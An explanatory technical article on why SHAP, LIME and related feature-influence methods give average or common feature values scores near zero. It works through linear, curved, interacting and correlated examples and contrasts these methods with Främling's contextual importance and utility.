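# Why feature-influence explanations give typical values scores near zero, and how that can mislead users

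## What do feature-influence explanations measure?

A feature-influence explanation gives each input to a machine-learning model a signed number, which represents how far that input moved a single output up or down from a reference point, usually the model's average output. The two best-known tools are SHAP and LIME. Demand for these explanations comes from fields where complex models now inform decisions about people. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) lists credit scoring, underwriting, medical diagnosis and crime prediction. Critics object that an input with an ordinary value tends to get a number near zero, even when changing that input would change the output a great deal, and that this will mislead people who read the explanation.

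A model, for present purposes, is a function that takes a list of features (age, income, floor area) and returns a number, the prediction. The single case under explanation is the instance. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* uses a model of apartment prices. The instance is an apartment of 50 square metres on the second floor, with a park nearby and a ban on cats. The model predicts €300,000, while its average prediction over all apartments is €310,000. A possible explanation of the gap gives the park +€30,000, the floor area +€10,000, the second floor €0 and the cat ban −€50,000. Those four numbers add up to −€10,000, so that

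prediction = baseline output + sum of influence scores

300,000 = 310,000 + 30,000 + 10,000 + 0 − 50,000

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) called every method with this structure an additive feature attribution method. They defined the explanation as a linear model, g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₘz′ₘ, in which each z′ is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is the baseline output, and each other φᵢ is the influence score of one feature. When every feature is present, the sum equals or approximates the prediction. Six existing methods, including LIME, fit this definition.

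Many different lists of scores add up to −€10,000, so an additive method also needs a rule for choosing one.

### Shapley values

The most popular rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the payout of a cooperative game among its players in 1953. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is the average amount by which profit rises when that person joins, over all the groups that could already be there. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with bringing the idea to machine learning in 2010 and 2014, and dates its wide adoption to Lundberg and Lee's paper. When the method is applied to a model's prediction, the features are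 the players, and the payout is the difference between that prediction and the average one.

The lecture *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation)*, from the course Interpretable Machine Learning at LMU Munich, works through an example. A model uses humidity, temperature and wind speed to predict how many bicycles people will rent on a given day. Its average prediction is 4,515, and its prediction for the day being explained is 2,573. To score humidity, one reveals the day's three values to the model in every possible order and records how much the prediction changes when humidity is revealed. Of the six possible orders, humidity comes first in two, last in two, and second in two, once after temperature and once after wind speed.

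| Values already revealed | Output without humidity | Output with humidity | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4,515 | 4,635 | +120 | 2/6 |
| temperature | 3,087 | 3,060 | −27 | 1/6 |
| wind speed | 4,359 | 4,450 | +91 | 1/6 |
| temperature and wind speed | 2,623 | 2,573 | −50 | 2/6 |

Humidity's Shapley value is the weighted average of these changes, +34. The same procedure gives −1,654 for temperature and −322 for wind speed. Together, the three values account for the full difference between 4,515 and 2,573 (4,515 + 34 − 1,654 − 322 = 2,573).

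Most models cannot run with an input missing. The usual way to estimate the "output without humidity" is to fill in humidity values from other days, run the model on each, and average the results. The cases that supply these values are called the background data.

Shapley values are attractive because, as Lundberg and Lee prove, they are the only scores in the additive class that have three properties together, once one has decided how to represent an absent feature. The scores sum exactly to the prediction. An absent feature scores zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score does not fall. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation, since the number of groups of features doubles with every added feature. SHAP, the family of methods and the software package that grew out of their paper, mostly estimates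 the values by sampling or uses shortcuts that suit particular kinds of model.

### The baseline and the background data

The theorem doesn't specify how to represent an absent feature, and the scores can depend heavily on that choice. Some methods use one fixed baseline input. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary this can be, using a linear model of height, weight and gender with a baseline of all zeros. A man's gender gets a score of zero if the data code men as 0, but −10 under an equivalent model if the data code men as 1.

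For that reason, many methods average over a set of background cases instead, but someone still has to choose the set. Merrick and Taly imagine a removals firm whose model outputs 1 ("hire") for every man and 0 for every woman. Nine in ten of the firm's applicants are men, so with real applicants as the background, the average output is 0.9 and a male applicant's sex gets a score of 0.1. If half the background cases are men, the average output is 0.5 and the score is 0.5. The applicant and the model are the same in both calculations, and sex alone determines the model's output.

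There is also more than one way to draw stand-in values from the same background. Lundberg and Lee's definition draws them only from cases that match the features already revealed. In practice, Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose estimator, skips the matching and draws from all the background cases. In the removals example, the model never uses skill at lifting, but the matching rule gives it a score of 0.05 because all the good lifters in the firm's data are men. Kernel SHAP gives it a score of zero. Chen and colleagues find the matching rule useful for tracing what information a model draws on, and the other method useful for describing the model's own arithmetic.

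The scores can still be correct, but each one is incomplete without the phrase "relative to these cases", which bar charts of scores seldom include.

### How LIME differs

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of the instance (for a text, by deleting words at random) and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original and limiting the number of features used. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation's feature scores. In one demonstration, a model sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic.

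In this original form, a coefficient is an influence score because it estimates the difference the word's presence makes, with its absence as the baseline. A coefficient on a raw number such as age would instead be a slope. LIME weights the copies by a rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee show that with such choices the scores, unlike Shapley values, need not add up to the prediction.

### Influence and importance

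The difference between a slope and an influence score is easiest to see in a linear model,

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each weight wᵢ gives the amount by which the output changes when feature i rises by one unit. It is the same for every instance. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, follows decision theory in calling this the importance of the feature. (Weights per euro and weights per year are not comparable as they stand, so the features need a common scale first.) The Shapley value of the same feature, with E[Xᵢ] for its average in the background data, is

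φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

The score still includes the weight, but multiplies it by the difference between this instance's value and the average. The scores for all features add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, as the additive form requires. (Lundberg and Lee give the baseline for this case as the intercept w₀, but the scores only add up correctly if the baseline is the average output.) So the weight measures how much a change in the feature would affect the output, while the score measures how far the feature's current value has moved the output from the baseline.

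Främling uses a student's weighted average grade as an example. A course's importance is its number of credits. Its utility, the decision-theory term for how good a result is, is the student's mark on a scale from 0 to 1. The average is the sum of each mark multiplied by its course's credits, divided by the total credits. This calculation doesn't use influence. Influence requires choosing a group of other students for comparison, and it shows which courses pulled this student's average above or below the group's.

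In an invented example, a student scores 70% in statistics, worth 20 credits, and 90% in history, worth 10, so her average is 76.7%. Her classmates average 70% in statistics and 75% in history. The previous year's students averaged 60% in statistics and 90% in history.

| Course | Share of credits (importance) | Mark (utility) | Influence against classmates | Influence against the previous year |
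|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 0.67 | 70% | 0 | +6.7 points |
| History | 0.33 | 90% | +5 points | 0 |

When the student is compared with her classmates, her statistics mark gets an influence score of zero. Yet statistics carries twice the credits of history, so ten more marks in it would raise her average by 6.7 points, compared with 3.3 for ten more in history. Changing the comparison group swaps the two influence scores without changing the credits or her marks.

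Most modern models lack the directly readable weights of a linear model, so Främling needs a separate method, contextual importance and utility, to apply the distinction to them.

### One word for two quantities

Främling (2022) observes in *Contextual Importance and Utility* that most authors use "effect", "influence", "significance" and "importance" interchangeably. For example, Lundberg and Lee call the score an "effect" in their definition and an "importance value" in their abstract. Ribeiro and colleagues caption a bar chart of LIME's scores as the importance of the most relevant words. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a study of uncertainty in LIME's output, treats features with large coefficients as the important ones. Chen and colleagues use "influence" for the coefficient of a linear model, which Främling calls importance.

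Software also describes influence scores as "importance", which spreads the habit to people who will never read the papers. The documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* calls a chart of a single instance's scores a "local feature importance plot". DataRobot's *SHAP reference*, a guide for the vendor's customers, presents SHAP values as a measure of a feature's importance that also shows direction. A smaller package, TransparentAI, titles a chart "Feature importance (using Shap)" and labels its axis "influence".

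The label has some justification when the chart covers many cases. SHAP's global bar plot shows the average size of each feature's scores, ignoring their signs. Främling tested such averages on the function 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄, using 1,000 random instances. Rescaled to sum to one, the averages were 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, matching the function's coefficients. So influence averaged over enough people can track importance closely, at least in a linear model with all features on the same scale. One person's scores may not track importance, however, and those are the only scores a person sees after receiving a decision.

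The apartment's second floor had a score of €0, which is compatible both with a model that ignores the floor and with one in which the tenth floor would add €40,000 and the second is ordinary. The chapter *Shapley Values* warns against reading the scores as forecasts of change: a Shapley value cannot support a statement such as "€300 more income would raise my credit score by five points", and a positive score does not imply that a higher feature value would raise the prediction further.

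The criticism of influence explanations therefore contains two claims, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is the mathematical claim that typical values, those at or near the average or in the most common category, score near zero even when the output depends heavily on the feature. The formula for the linear model shows this for averages, but it does not show how far the result holds for models with curves, thresholds and interactions. The second claim is that readers who see a score near zero conclude that the feature does not matter. Främling suggests that scores near zero may be misinterpreted, but his experiments compare the output of explanation methods and involve no readers.

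## Why does a typical value get a score near zero?

The reason is easiest to see in a linear model. While feature i is hidden, the stand-in values from the background data add wᵢE[Xᵢ] to the output on average. Revealing the feature replaces that amount with wᵢxᵢ and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged. The average change is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) wherever feature i comes in the order, so this is its Shapley value.

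If the instance has the average value for a feature, the bracket is zero, so the score is zero however large the weight. Lundberg and Lee give the formula for independent features and credit it to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, so the formula predates SHAP.

For example, in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used three of the ten features: body mass index (coefficient 399), one blood serum measurement (291) and blood pressure (4.9). By the formula, a patient with exactly the average body mass index would get a score of zero for it, the same score as the seven features the model ignores.

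Few patients are exactly average, but many are close enough to the mean to get a small score. Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. About 38% of patients then lie within half a standard deviation of the mean, so their scores are within 0.5wσ of zero. Moving the feature from its 5th to its 95th percentile would change the output by about 3.3wσ. The scores of these patients are therefore at most about 15% of that change in size.

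### The score as an average of comparisons

Averaging comparisons with individual reference cases gives the same zero and shows more clearly what the score leaves out. For example, a feature might contribute 0.4x to the output, with x = 0.5 in the instance being explained. Compared with a reference case where x = 0, this value raises the output by 0.2. Compared with one where x = 1, it lowers the output by 0.2. If these two cases are the background data, the score is the mean of +0.2 and −0.2, which is zero.

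This works for any model, linear or not. Sundararajan and Najmi define random baseline Shapley, one version of the Shapley value, as the expected score when the baseline is a randomly drawn case. Chen and colleagues note that when Shapley values use stand-ins from all the background cases, as those estimated by Kernel SHAP do, they are averages of scores against single baselines.

If the reference cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the individual comparisons range from +0.2 to −0.2, with an average size of 0.1 ignoring sign. Almost all of them are nonzero, whereas every comparison for a feature the model ignores is exactly zero. The positive and negative comparisons cancel when averaged, so both features get a score of zero.

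*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines three kinds of irrelevance. A feature is globally irrelevant if the model's output never depends on it. It is locally irrelevant if the output doesn't depend on it anywhere in some neighbourhood of the instance. It is pointwise irrelevant if the slope of the output with respect to the feature is zero at the instance. Global irrelevance implies local irrelevance, which implies pointwise irrelevance, so the pointwise condition is the easiest to meet. The feature above has a Shapley value of zero at x = 0.5, but its slope there is 0.4, so a zero score doesn't establish even pointwise irrelevance.

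### Curved effects

Many models are additive without being linear. In an additive model, each feature contributes through its own curve, f(x) = w₀ + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ). The derivation for the linear model carries over with gᵢ(xᵢ) in place of wᵢxᵢ:

φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)]

The formula gives a value a score of zero when its effect equals the average effect. The average value has that effect if the relationship between the feature and the model's output is a straight line, but usually not if it is a curve, so an average value can have a nonzero score.

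Suppose g(x) = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. A risk that rises when a measurement is either too low or too high has roughly this shape. The average value of x is 0, but the average of x² is 1/3, so an instance at x = 0 scores −1/3, the lowest score the feature can produce. The values that score zero are about −0.58 and +0.58, and few people would call either one typical. The slope at x = 0 is also zero, so the feature is pointwise irrelevant where its score is most negative.

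When the data are skewed, a typical value can get a nonzero score even if the model is linear. Suppose nine applicants earn €30,000 and a tenth earns €130,000, and a model adds one point for every €1,000. The mean income is €40,000, so the nine applicants who earn €30,000 each score −10 and the tenth scores +90.

The formula describes models that are close to additive, which may include many real ones. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) cites work in which additive models, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features, matched the best available accuracy on many tabular data sets. As a check, the paper proposes training an additive model on the same data as the complex one. If the additive model is as accurate, SHAP's explanations can generally be trusted. This check addresses the concern that Shapley values blur the interactions between features. Even when a model passes, a feature with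 a steep curve can still get a score of zero, because the zero comes from the comparison with the average and can occur without any interaction.

### Common categories

The more common value of a yes/no feature scores closer to zero, even though the feature has no middle value. Suppose "yes" adds w to the output and 95% of people in the background data have "yes". The average contribution is 0.95w, so a person with "yes" scores w − 0.95w = 0.05w, and a person with "no" scores 0 − 0.95w = −0.95w. The male applicant in Merrick and Taly's removals firm example scored 0.1 for the same reason, because 90% of the applicants were men.

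| Share with "yes" | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Average size of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.50w | −0.50w | 0.50w |
| 80% | +0.20w | −0.80w | 0.32w |
| 95% | +0.05w | −0.95w | 0.095w |
| 99% | +0.01w | −0.99w | 0.02w |

In every row, switching from "yes" to "no" lowers the output by w, and only the split between the two scores changes. At 50%, neither score is near zero. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) works through this case for a model that adds two such features together. At 99%, almost everybody gets a score that looks negligible, and one person in a hundred gets a score that reflects nearly the full effect.

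The last column matters for charts that average the size of the scores over many people and present the result as a feature's importance. If half of people had one yes/no feature and 95% had another with the same weight, the first would appear about five times as important on such a chart. Främling found that average influence matched importance with random instances, but this depended on all his features varying to the same degree.

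Suppose a feature has more than two categories and a share p of people belong to one of them. That category's score is (1 − p) times the gap between its effect and the average effect of everyone else's categories. A common category's score is therefore a small fraction of the gap, though it can still be noticeable if the gap is very large.

### Interactions

The effect of one feature often depends on the value of another. The simplest example is a product, f = x₁x₂. Suppose both features range evenly and independently from 0 to 1. The instance x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 1 gives an output of 0.5, compared with an average of 0.25. We can reveal the two values in either order.

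| Order | Change when x₁ appears | Change when x₂ appears |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 0.25 → 0.25, or 0 | 0.25 → 0.5, or +0.25 |
| x₂ first | 0.5 → 0.5, or 0 | 0.25 → 0.5, or +0.25 |
| Shapley value | 0 | +0.25 |

The explanation gives x₂ all the credit and x₁ a score of zero, even though x₁ could change the output more. With x₂ fixed at 1, changing x₁ from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 1, the model's whole range. Changing x₂ with x₁ fixed at 0.5 moves the output only from 0 to 0.5.

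Enouen and Liu give a general formula that explains the result. Any function can be split into a constant, a separate effect for each feature, and a further effect for each group of features that interact. A feature's Shapley value is its own effect plus an equal share of the effect of every group it belongs to. For the product, the pieces are

x₁x₂ = 0.25 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) + (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5)

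The score of x₁ is the second term plus half of the last, and both contain the factor (x₁ − 0.5), so x₁ = 0.5 scores zero for any value of x₂. The average value of x₁ also scores zero in any other model whose output is linear in x₁ when the other features are fixed, provided that x₁ is independent of them. If the output is not linear in x₁, the average value can score above or below zero, as it does for x². With interactions, an atypical value can also score zero, because the feature can raise the output in some orders and lower it in others.

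### Correlated features

The explanation so far has assumed either that features are independent or that stand-in values are drawn without regard to the values already revealed in the calculation. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) calls the second approach interventional and gives w(x − μ) as the resulting score in a linear model, where μ is the mean. The alternative is to draw stand-ins only from cases that match the revealed values, but then the formula fails when features are correlated. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) derives a formula for this case that replaces the overall average E[Xᵢ] with the average among people who share the values revealed so far, which changes from step to step.

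Suppose a model adds height and weight, both in standard units with a mean of 0, and that the two follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. A tall person of average weight might have a height of 1 and a weight of 0, so the output is 1. If weight comes first, revealing it doesn't change the expected output. If height comes first, the matching cases are other people of that height, whose average weight is 0.8, so the expected output is 1.8. Revealing the weight then lowers the output to 1, a change of −0.8. The Shapley value of weight is the mean of 0 and −0.8, which is −0.4. This score is negative under the matching rule because an average weight is low for someone so tall. Without matching, weight scores 0 and height scores 1.

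Matching can also remove the effect altogether as an artifact of sparse data, because exact matches are rare when features are continuous. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if no other case in the data shares any of the instance's values, the first feature revealed receives the whole gap between the prediction and the average, and the rest receive nothing. Averaged over all orders, every feature then gets the same score. They report that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data produced this result. An average body mass index would no longer score zero, but the seven features that the model ignores would also get nonzero scores. Counting near matches as matches helps, although the scores then depend on how near a match has to be.

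Even with good estimates, an average value can get a nonzero score because a correlated feature has an unusual value. In the removals example, lifting skill got 0.05 from sex this way. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, criticise the matching rule for spreading credit like this.

Even without matching, correlation can also move the score away from zero if the model contains interactions. If the two features in the product x₁x₂ are always equal in the background data, the average output rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because high values are now multiplied by high values. Revealing x₁ = 0.5 first breaks the pairing and lowers the average to 1/4. The score of x₁ becomes −1/24, or about −0.04, which is near zero but no longer exactly zero.

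### Single baselines and integrated gradients

If the explanation uses a single baseline input instead of background data, a feature with the same value in the instance and the baseline scores exactly zero, for a model of any shape. Revealing the feature replaces a number with the same number, so the output doesn't change, whatever order the features are revealed in.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with their linear model of height, weight and gender. When the baseline is the mean of each feature, a man of average height and weight gets zero for both. The mean baseline does fix a problem with the all-zeros baseline, since his gender now gets the same score under either coding, but the baseline person is part male and part female, which matches nobody in the data. They describe the same limitation for images, where a pixel that matches the baseline cannot get any credit, so a mean baseline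 biases the explanation against regions that look like the average picture.

When the mean is the only baseline, an average value scores exactly zero. In the x² example, the value 0 scored −1/3 against the background data, but it scores 0 against a baseline of 0.

Integrated gradients, a method for models whose output has a slope at every point, behaves the same way. It moves along a straight line from the baseline input b to the instance x, adds up the slope of the output with respect to each feature along the way, and multiplies the total by how far that feature moved. Sundararajan and Najmi present it as an extension of the Shapley idea to continuous inputs:

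score of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average slope with respect to feature i along the line)

A feature gets a score of zero whenever its value equals its baseline value, however steep the slope. For the product x₁x₂ at (0.5, 1), a baseline of (0.5, 0.5) gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.25. A baseline of (0, 0) gives each a score of 0.25.

In practice the baseline is often all zeros. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, call this the standard practice for neural networks and describe a weakness they name zero-baseline insensitivity. If each feature records whether something is present (1) or absent (0), every absent thing has the baseline value and so scores zero, for every instance. A borrower's clean record would score zero, although an earlier default might lead to rejection. With real borrowers as background data, the score would at least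 differ from zero. If 3% of them had defaulted and a default lowered the model's output by 60 points, the clean record would score +1.8.

Engineers can also choose a baseline of averages unintentionally by choosing zeros. They commonly standardise features before training by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Izzo and colleagues note that an all-zeros baseline is then the same as a baseline of averages. A person with typical values therefore gets scores near zero because of a routine step in preparing the data.

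### LIME

For numerical data, LIME groups values into bins, a step its version for text does not need. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the default version of the software, which divides each feature into four bins with equal numbers of people in them. To generate an altered case, LIME picks a bin at random for each feature and a value within that bin. It marks each feature 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the instance's value and 0 if it doesn't, then fits its linear model to those markers.

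Given enough altered cases, the coefficient in a linear model settles at

βᵢ = wᵢ × (mean of the instance's own bin − average of the other bins' means)

This closely resembles the Shapley formula, with the instance's bin in place of its exact value and the other bins in place of the background data. For an additive model, the result is the average effect in the instance's bin minus the mean of the average effects in the other bins.

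Whether a central value scores zero depends on the number of bins. If a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10, four bins have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. A value just above 0 falls in the third bin, and the other three means average −0.83, so its score is (2.5 + 0.83)w, or about 3.3w. A value just below 0 falls in the second bin and scores −3.3w, while a value in the top bin scores 10w. Central values therefore score a third as much as extreme ones, and the sign flips at the median. With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. A central value now falls in the middle bin, whose mean equals the average of the others, so it scores 0. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on a linear model with ten features. When they changed the number of bins from four to five, all ten coefficients fell to nearly zero. They call this a cancellation phenomenon and consider it a defect, because a setting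 unrelated to the model can erase meaningful features from the explanation.

A typical value can still get a score near zero when the feature is split into four bins. If the quarters of an income distribution have means of €10,000, €20,000, €30,000 and €60,000, the third quarter's mean equals the average of the other three. Everyone between the median and the 75th percentile would get a score of about zero for income.

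LIME's zeros can also come from a parameter setting. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis by the same two researchers, studied a variant of LIME that weights altered cases by their actual distance from the instance. A parameter called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, a bandwidth of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. A bandwidth of 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation, although the model depends on both features equally. The later analysis found that the bandwidth has no such effect for linear models under the default weights.

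Some implementations of LIME skip the bins. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a result that LIME's scores are then close to the model's slope at the instance, which does not shrink just because the instance is average. The table below applies each method to a value at the mean of its feature, first for the model 0.4x with x spread evenly from 0 to 1, then for the model x² with x spread evenly from −1 to 1.

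| Method | 0.4x at x = 0.5 | x² at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, averaged over background data | 0 | −0.33 |
| Shapley value or integrated gradients, baseline at the mean | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value or integrated gradients, baseline at zero | +0.20 | 0 |
| LIME, four bins | +0.07 or −0.07 | −0.33 |
| LIME, five bins | 0 | −0.40 |
| Slope at the instance | 0.40 | 0 |

Both features can change the output a lot, the first by 0.4 and the second by 1. The slope shows this for the straight line, but it is zero at the bottom of the curve, where a small step barely changes the output even though a large step changes it a great deal. Measuring how much a feature can change the output requires measuring how far the output moves over the feature's whole range.

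## How can importance be measured separately from influence?

One way is to vary a feature across all its possible values, hold every other feature at the instance's value, and record the lowest and highest outputs. Contextual importance (CI), the measure behind Främling's criticism, is the difference between those two outputs divided by the output's full range. If a feature x between 0 and 1 adds 0.4x to an output that ranges from 0 to 1, its CI is 0.4 for every instance. For the model x², with x between −1 and 1, CI is 1 everywhere, including at x = 0, where the slope is zero.

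### From decision support to neural networks

Kary Främling is a professor of data science at Umeå University in Sweden. His university staff profile, *Kary Främling*, dates the method to his doctoral research between 1991 and 1996. The university's page about his research group, *XAI*, translates the title of his French thesis as *Learning and Explaining Preferences with Neural Networks for Multiple Criteria Decision Making*.

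Multiple criteria decision making develops tools for choosing between options that differ in several ways, such as cars that differ in size, performance and price. A common tool is the weighted sum, which works like the student's average grade described earlier, with criteria in place of courses. In *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model* (2020), Främling imagines a system whose explanation for recommending a car is that it has a good size, decent performance and a reasonable price, and that these features are very important. The car's marks on each criterion determine words like "good" and "decent", and the weights determine which features are worth mentioning.

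A neural network has no such weights to read off, and a feature's importance can change from case to case. The outdoor temperature matters a great deal to someone standing outside and very little to someone indoors. Whether 20°C is comfortable depends on whether the person is wearing winter clothes. Främling therefore calculates a new weight and mark for each instance and calls them contextual.

The idea attracted little attention at first. According to *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* (Främling, Westberg and colleagues, 2021), no paper on the method appeared between 1996 and 2019, by which time LIME and SHAP were well established.

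### Contextual importance and contextual utility

Let y be the model's output for the instance. Let lowᵢ and highᵢ be the lowest and highest outputs that feature i can produce while the other features keep their values, and let MIN and MAX be the limits of the output as a whole. Then

CIᵢ = (highᵢ − lowᵢ) / (MAX − MIN)

CUᵢ = (y − lowᵢ) / (highᵢ − lowᵢ)

CU, the contextual utility, is 0 if the feature has the worst value it could have for this instance and 1 if it has the best. MIN and MAX are 0 and 1 for a model that outputs a probability. For a model that predicts a quantity such as a price, Främling uses the lowest and highest outputs in the training data.

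"Best" means whatever gives the highest output, unless the user decides otherwise. In Främling's example, a model predicts house prices between $5,000 and $50,000. A seller wants a high price, so $50,000 has a utility of 1. A buyer may prefer to give $5,000 a utility of 1 instead, which replaces each CU with 1 − CU and leaves CI unchanged.

The function sin(r)/r, where r is the distance from the origin to (x₁, x₂), shows how the two numbers work for a curved model. Its graph looks like a sombrero, with a peak of 1 in the middle and ripples around it that dip as low as −0.217. Främling and colleagues examine the point (−7.5, −1.5), where the output is 0.128, and let each feature range from −10 to 10.

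| Feature varied | Lowest output | Highest output | CI | CU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −0.217 | 0.664 | 0.724 | 0.392 |
| x₂ | −0.091 | 0.128 | 0.180 | 1 |

At this point x₁ is about four times as important as x₂. The value of x₂ is already the best available, so changing it alone could only lower the output.

Readers can get the same numbers from a plot with the feature on the horizontal axis, the output on the vertical axis, and a dot for the instance. CI is the vertical distance between the curve's lowest and highest points, as a share of the full output range. CU is the dot's height above the lowest point, as a share of that distance. Främling counts this as an advantage because readers can check an explanation against the model's behaviour by eye.

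CI gives different results for two of the earlier examples. For the product x₁x₂ at (0.5, 1), the Shapley values were 0 and 0.25, but the CI values are 1 and 0.5, which reverses the ranking of the features. In Merrick and Taly's removals firm example, the score for an applicant's sex was 0.1 or 0.5 depending on the background data. Its CI is 1 in both cases, because changing the applicant's sex moves the output from one end of its range to the other.

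### How the software finds the extremes

The calculation needs only lowᵢ and highᵢ. *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (Främling, 2024) describes how the software estimates them by trying different feature values. For a categorical feature, it tries every category. For a numerical feature, it tries the instance's own value, the smallest and largest values allowed, and random values in between. It runs the model on 100 samples by default. If the user sets no limits for a feature, the software takes them from the training data.

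The estimates are exact when the output only rises or only falls as the feature increases, because the extremes then lie at the ends of the feature's range. If the curve peaks in the middle, the random values may miss the peak, so the estimated range of outputs can be too narrow but never too wide.

The program uses the training data only to find each feature's limits, and doesn't take into account how many people have each value in between. So it doesn't need background data the way SHAP does.

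### Contextual influence

To compare his method with SHAP and LIME, Främling also defined an influence score of his own:

contextual influence = CI × (CU − baseline utility)

The baseline utility is normally 0.5, halfway between the worst and best outputs the feature can produce. Främling argues that a fixed baseline has a meaning people can understand, such as "averagely good", and that it is the same for every feature and every data set.

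For a linear model, the formula simplifies to

wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ) / (MAX − MIN)

where mᵢ is the midpoint between the smallest and largest values of the feature. Apart from the rescaling, this is the Shapley formula with the midpoint in place of the average. Contextual influence therefore has the same blind spot, moved to a different place. A feature at the midpoint of its range scores zero however large its weight.

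The midpoint and the average can be far apart. In the earlier example, nine applicants earned €30,000 and a tenth earned €130,000, and the nine had Shapley values of −10. Using the midpoint of €80,000 as the baseline would put them 50 points below it before rescaling, so one rich applicant can make the most common income look like a serious disadvantage.

Unlike Shapley values, contextual influence scores need not add up to any particular total. Främling and colleagues don't treat them as a core part of the method, and consider explanations based on influence less expressive than those that show contextual importance (CI) and contextual utility (CU) separately.

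### Null explanations and the potential influence plot

Främling calls an explanation "null" when all its influence scores are zero. SHAP can produce a null explanation for an instance whose features all have average values, and Främling accepts that LIME and contextual influence can too. He is concerned that the feature with the highest contextual importance (CI) may then have an influence of zero, which could mislead users.

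His alternative is the potential influence plot. Each feature gets a pale bar whose length is its CI, and a solid bar covers a share of the pale bar equal to CU, from none of it at 0 to all of it at 1. An average instance no longer gives an empty chart, because the length of the pale bar doesn't depend on a comparison with the average.

The solid part of each bar, CI × CU, is how far the output could fall if the feature took its worst value. The uncovered part, CI × (1 − CU), is how far it could rise if the feature took its best value. Both are shares of the output range, so they convert easily to percentage points for a model that outputs a probability.

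Främling demonstrates the plot on a model that estimates a passenger's chance of surviving the Titanic. For the example passenger, an eight-year-old boy travelling alone in first class, the model estimates a 61% chance. The last two columns below follow from the CI and CU values the software reported.

| Feature | CI | CU | Possible fall (points) | Possible rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.67 | 0.91 | 61 | 6 |
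| Sex | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0 | 27 |
| Parents or children aboard | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0 | 19 |
| Fare | 0.18 | 0.72 | 13 | 5 |
| Siblings or spouse aboard | 0.16 | 0.56 | 9 | 7 |
| Class | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1 | 7 |

His age has the longest bar, almost all of it solid, because a different age could lower his chance a lot but raise it only slightly. Being male lowers his chance the most. The model predicts a chance of about 88% for a girl with otherwise identical details.

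Främling suggests that a person refused credit could use such a plot to see which features have the most room for improvement. He acknowledges that the plot doesn't show which value would bring the improvement, whether the person could achieve it, or what it would cost. The possible rises also can't be added together, because each one assumes that everything else stays the same, and changing one feature can alter the bars of all the others.

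### Tests on known functions

The clearest test uses a function so simple that we know the right answers in advance. In 2023, Främling used f = 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄, with each feature between 0 and 1, and trained a linear model on all 194,481 combinations of values in steps of 0.05. He then explained the model's output for the instance with all four features at 0.5. The scores below are averages over 50 runs.

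| Feature | CI | CU | Contextual influence | Shapley value | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.004 | −0.003 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| x₃ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| x₄ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

CI recovers the weights, and all three influence methods give roughly zero, as expected from the formulas. The packages for Shapley values and LIME estimate their scores by sampling, so the scores scatter around zero and their signs change at random between runs. x₁ might appear to raise the output in one run and lower it in the next.

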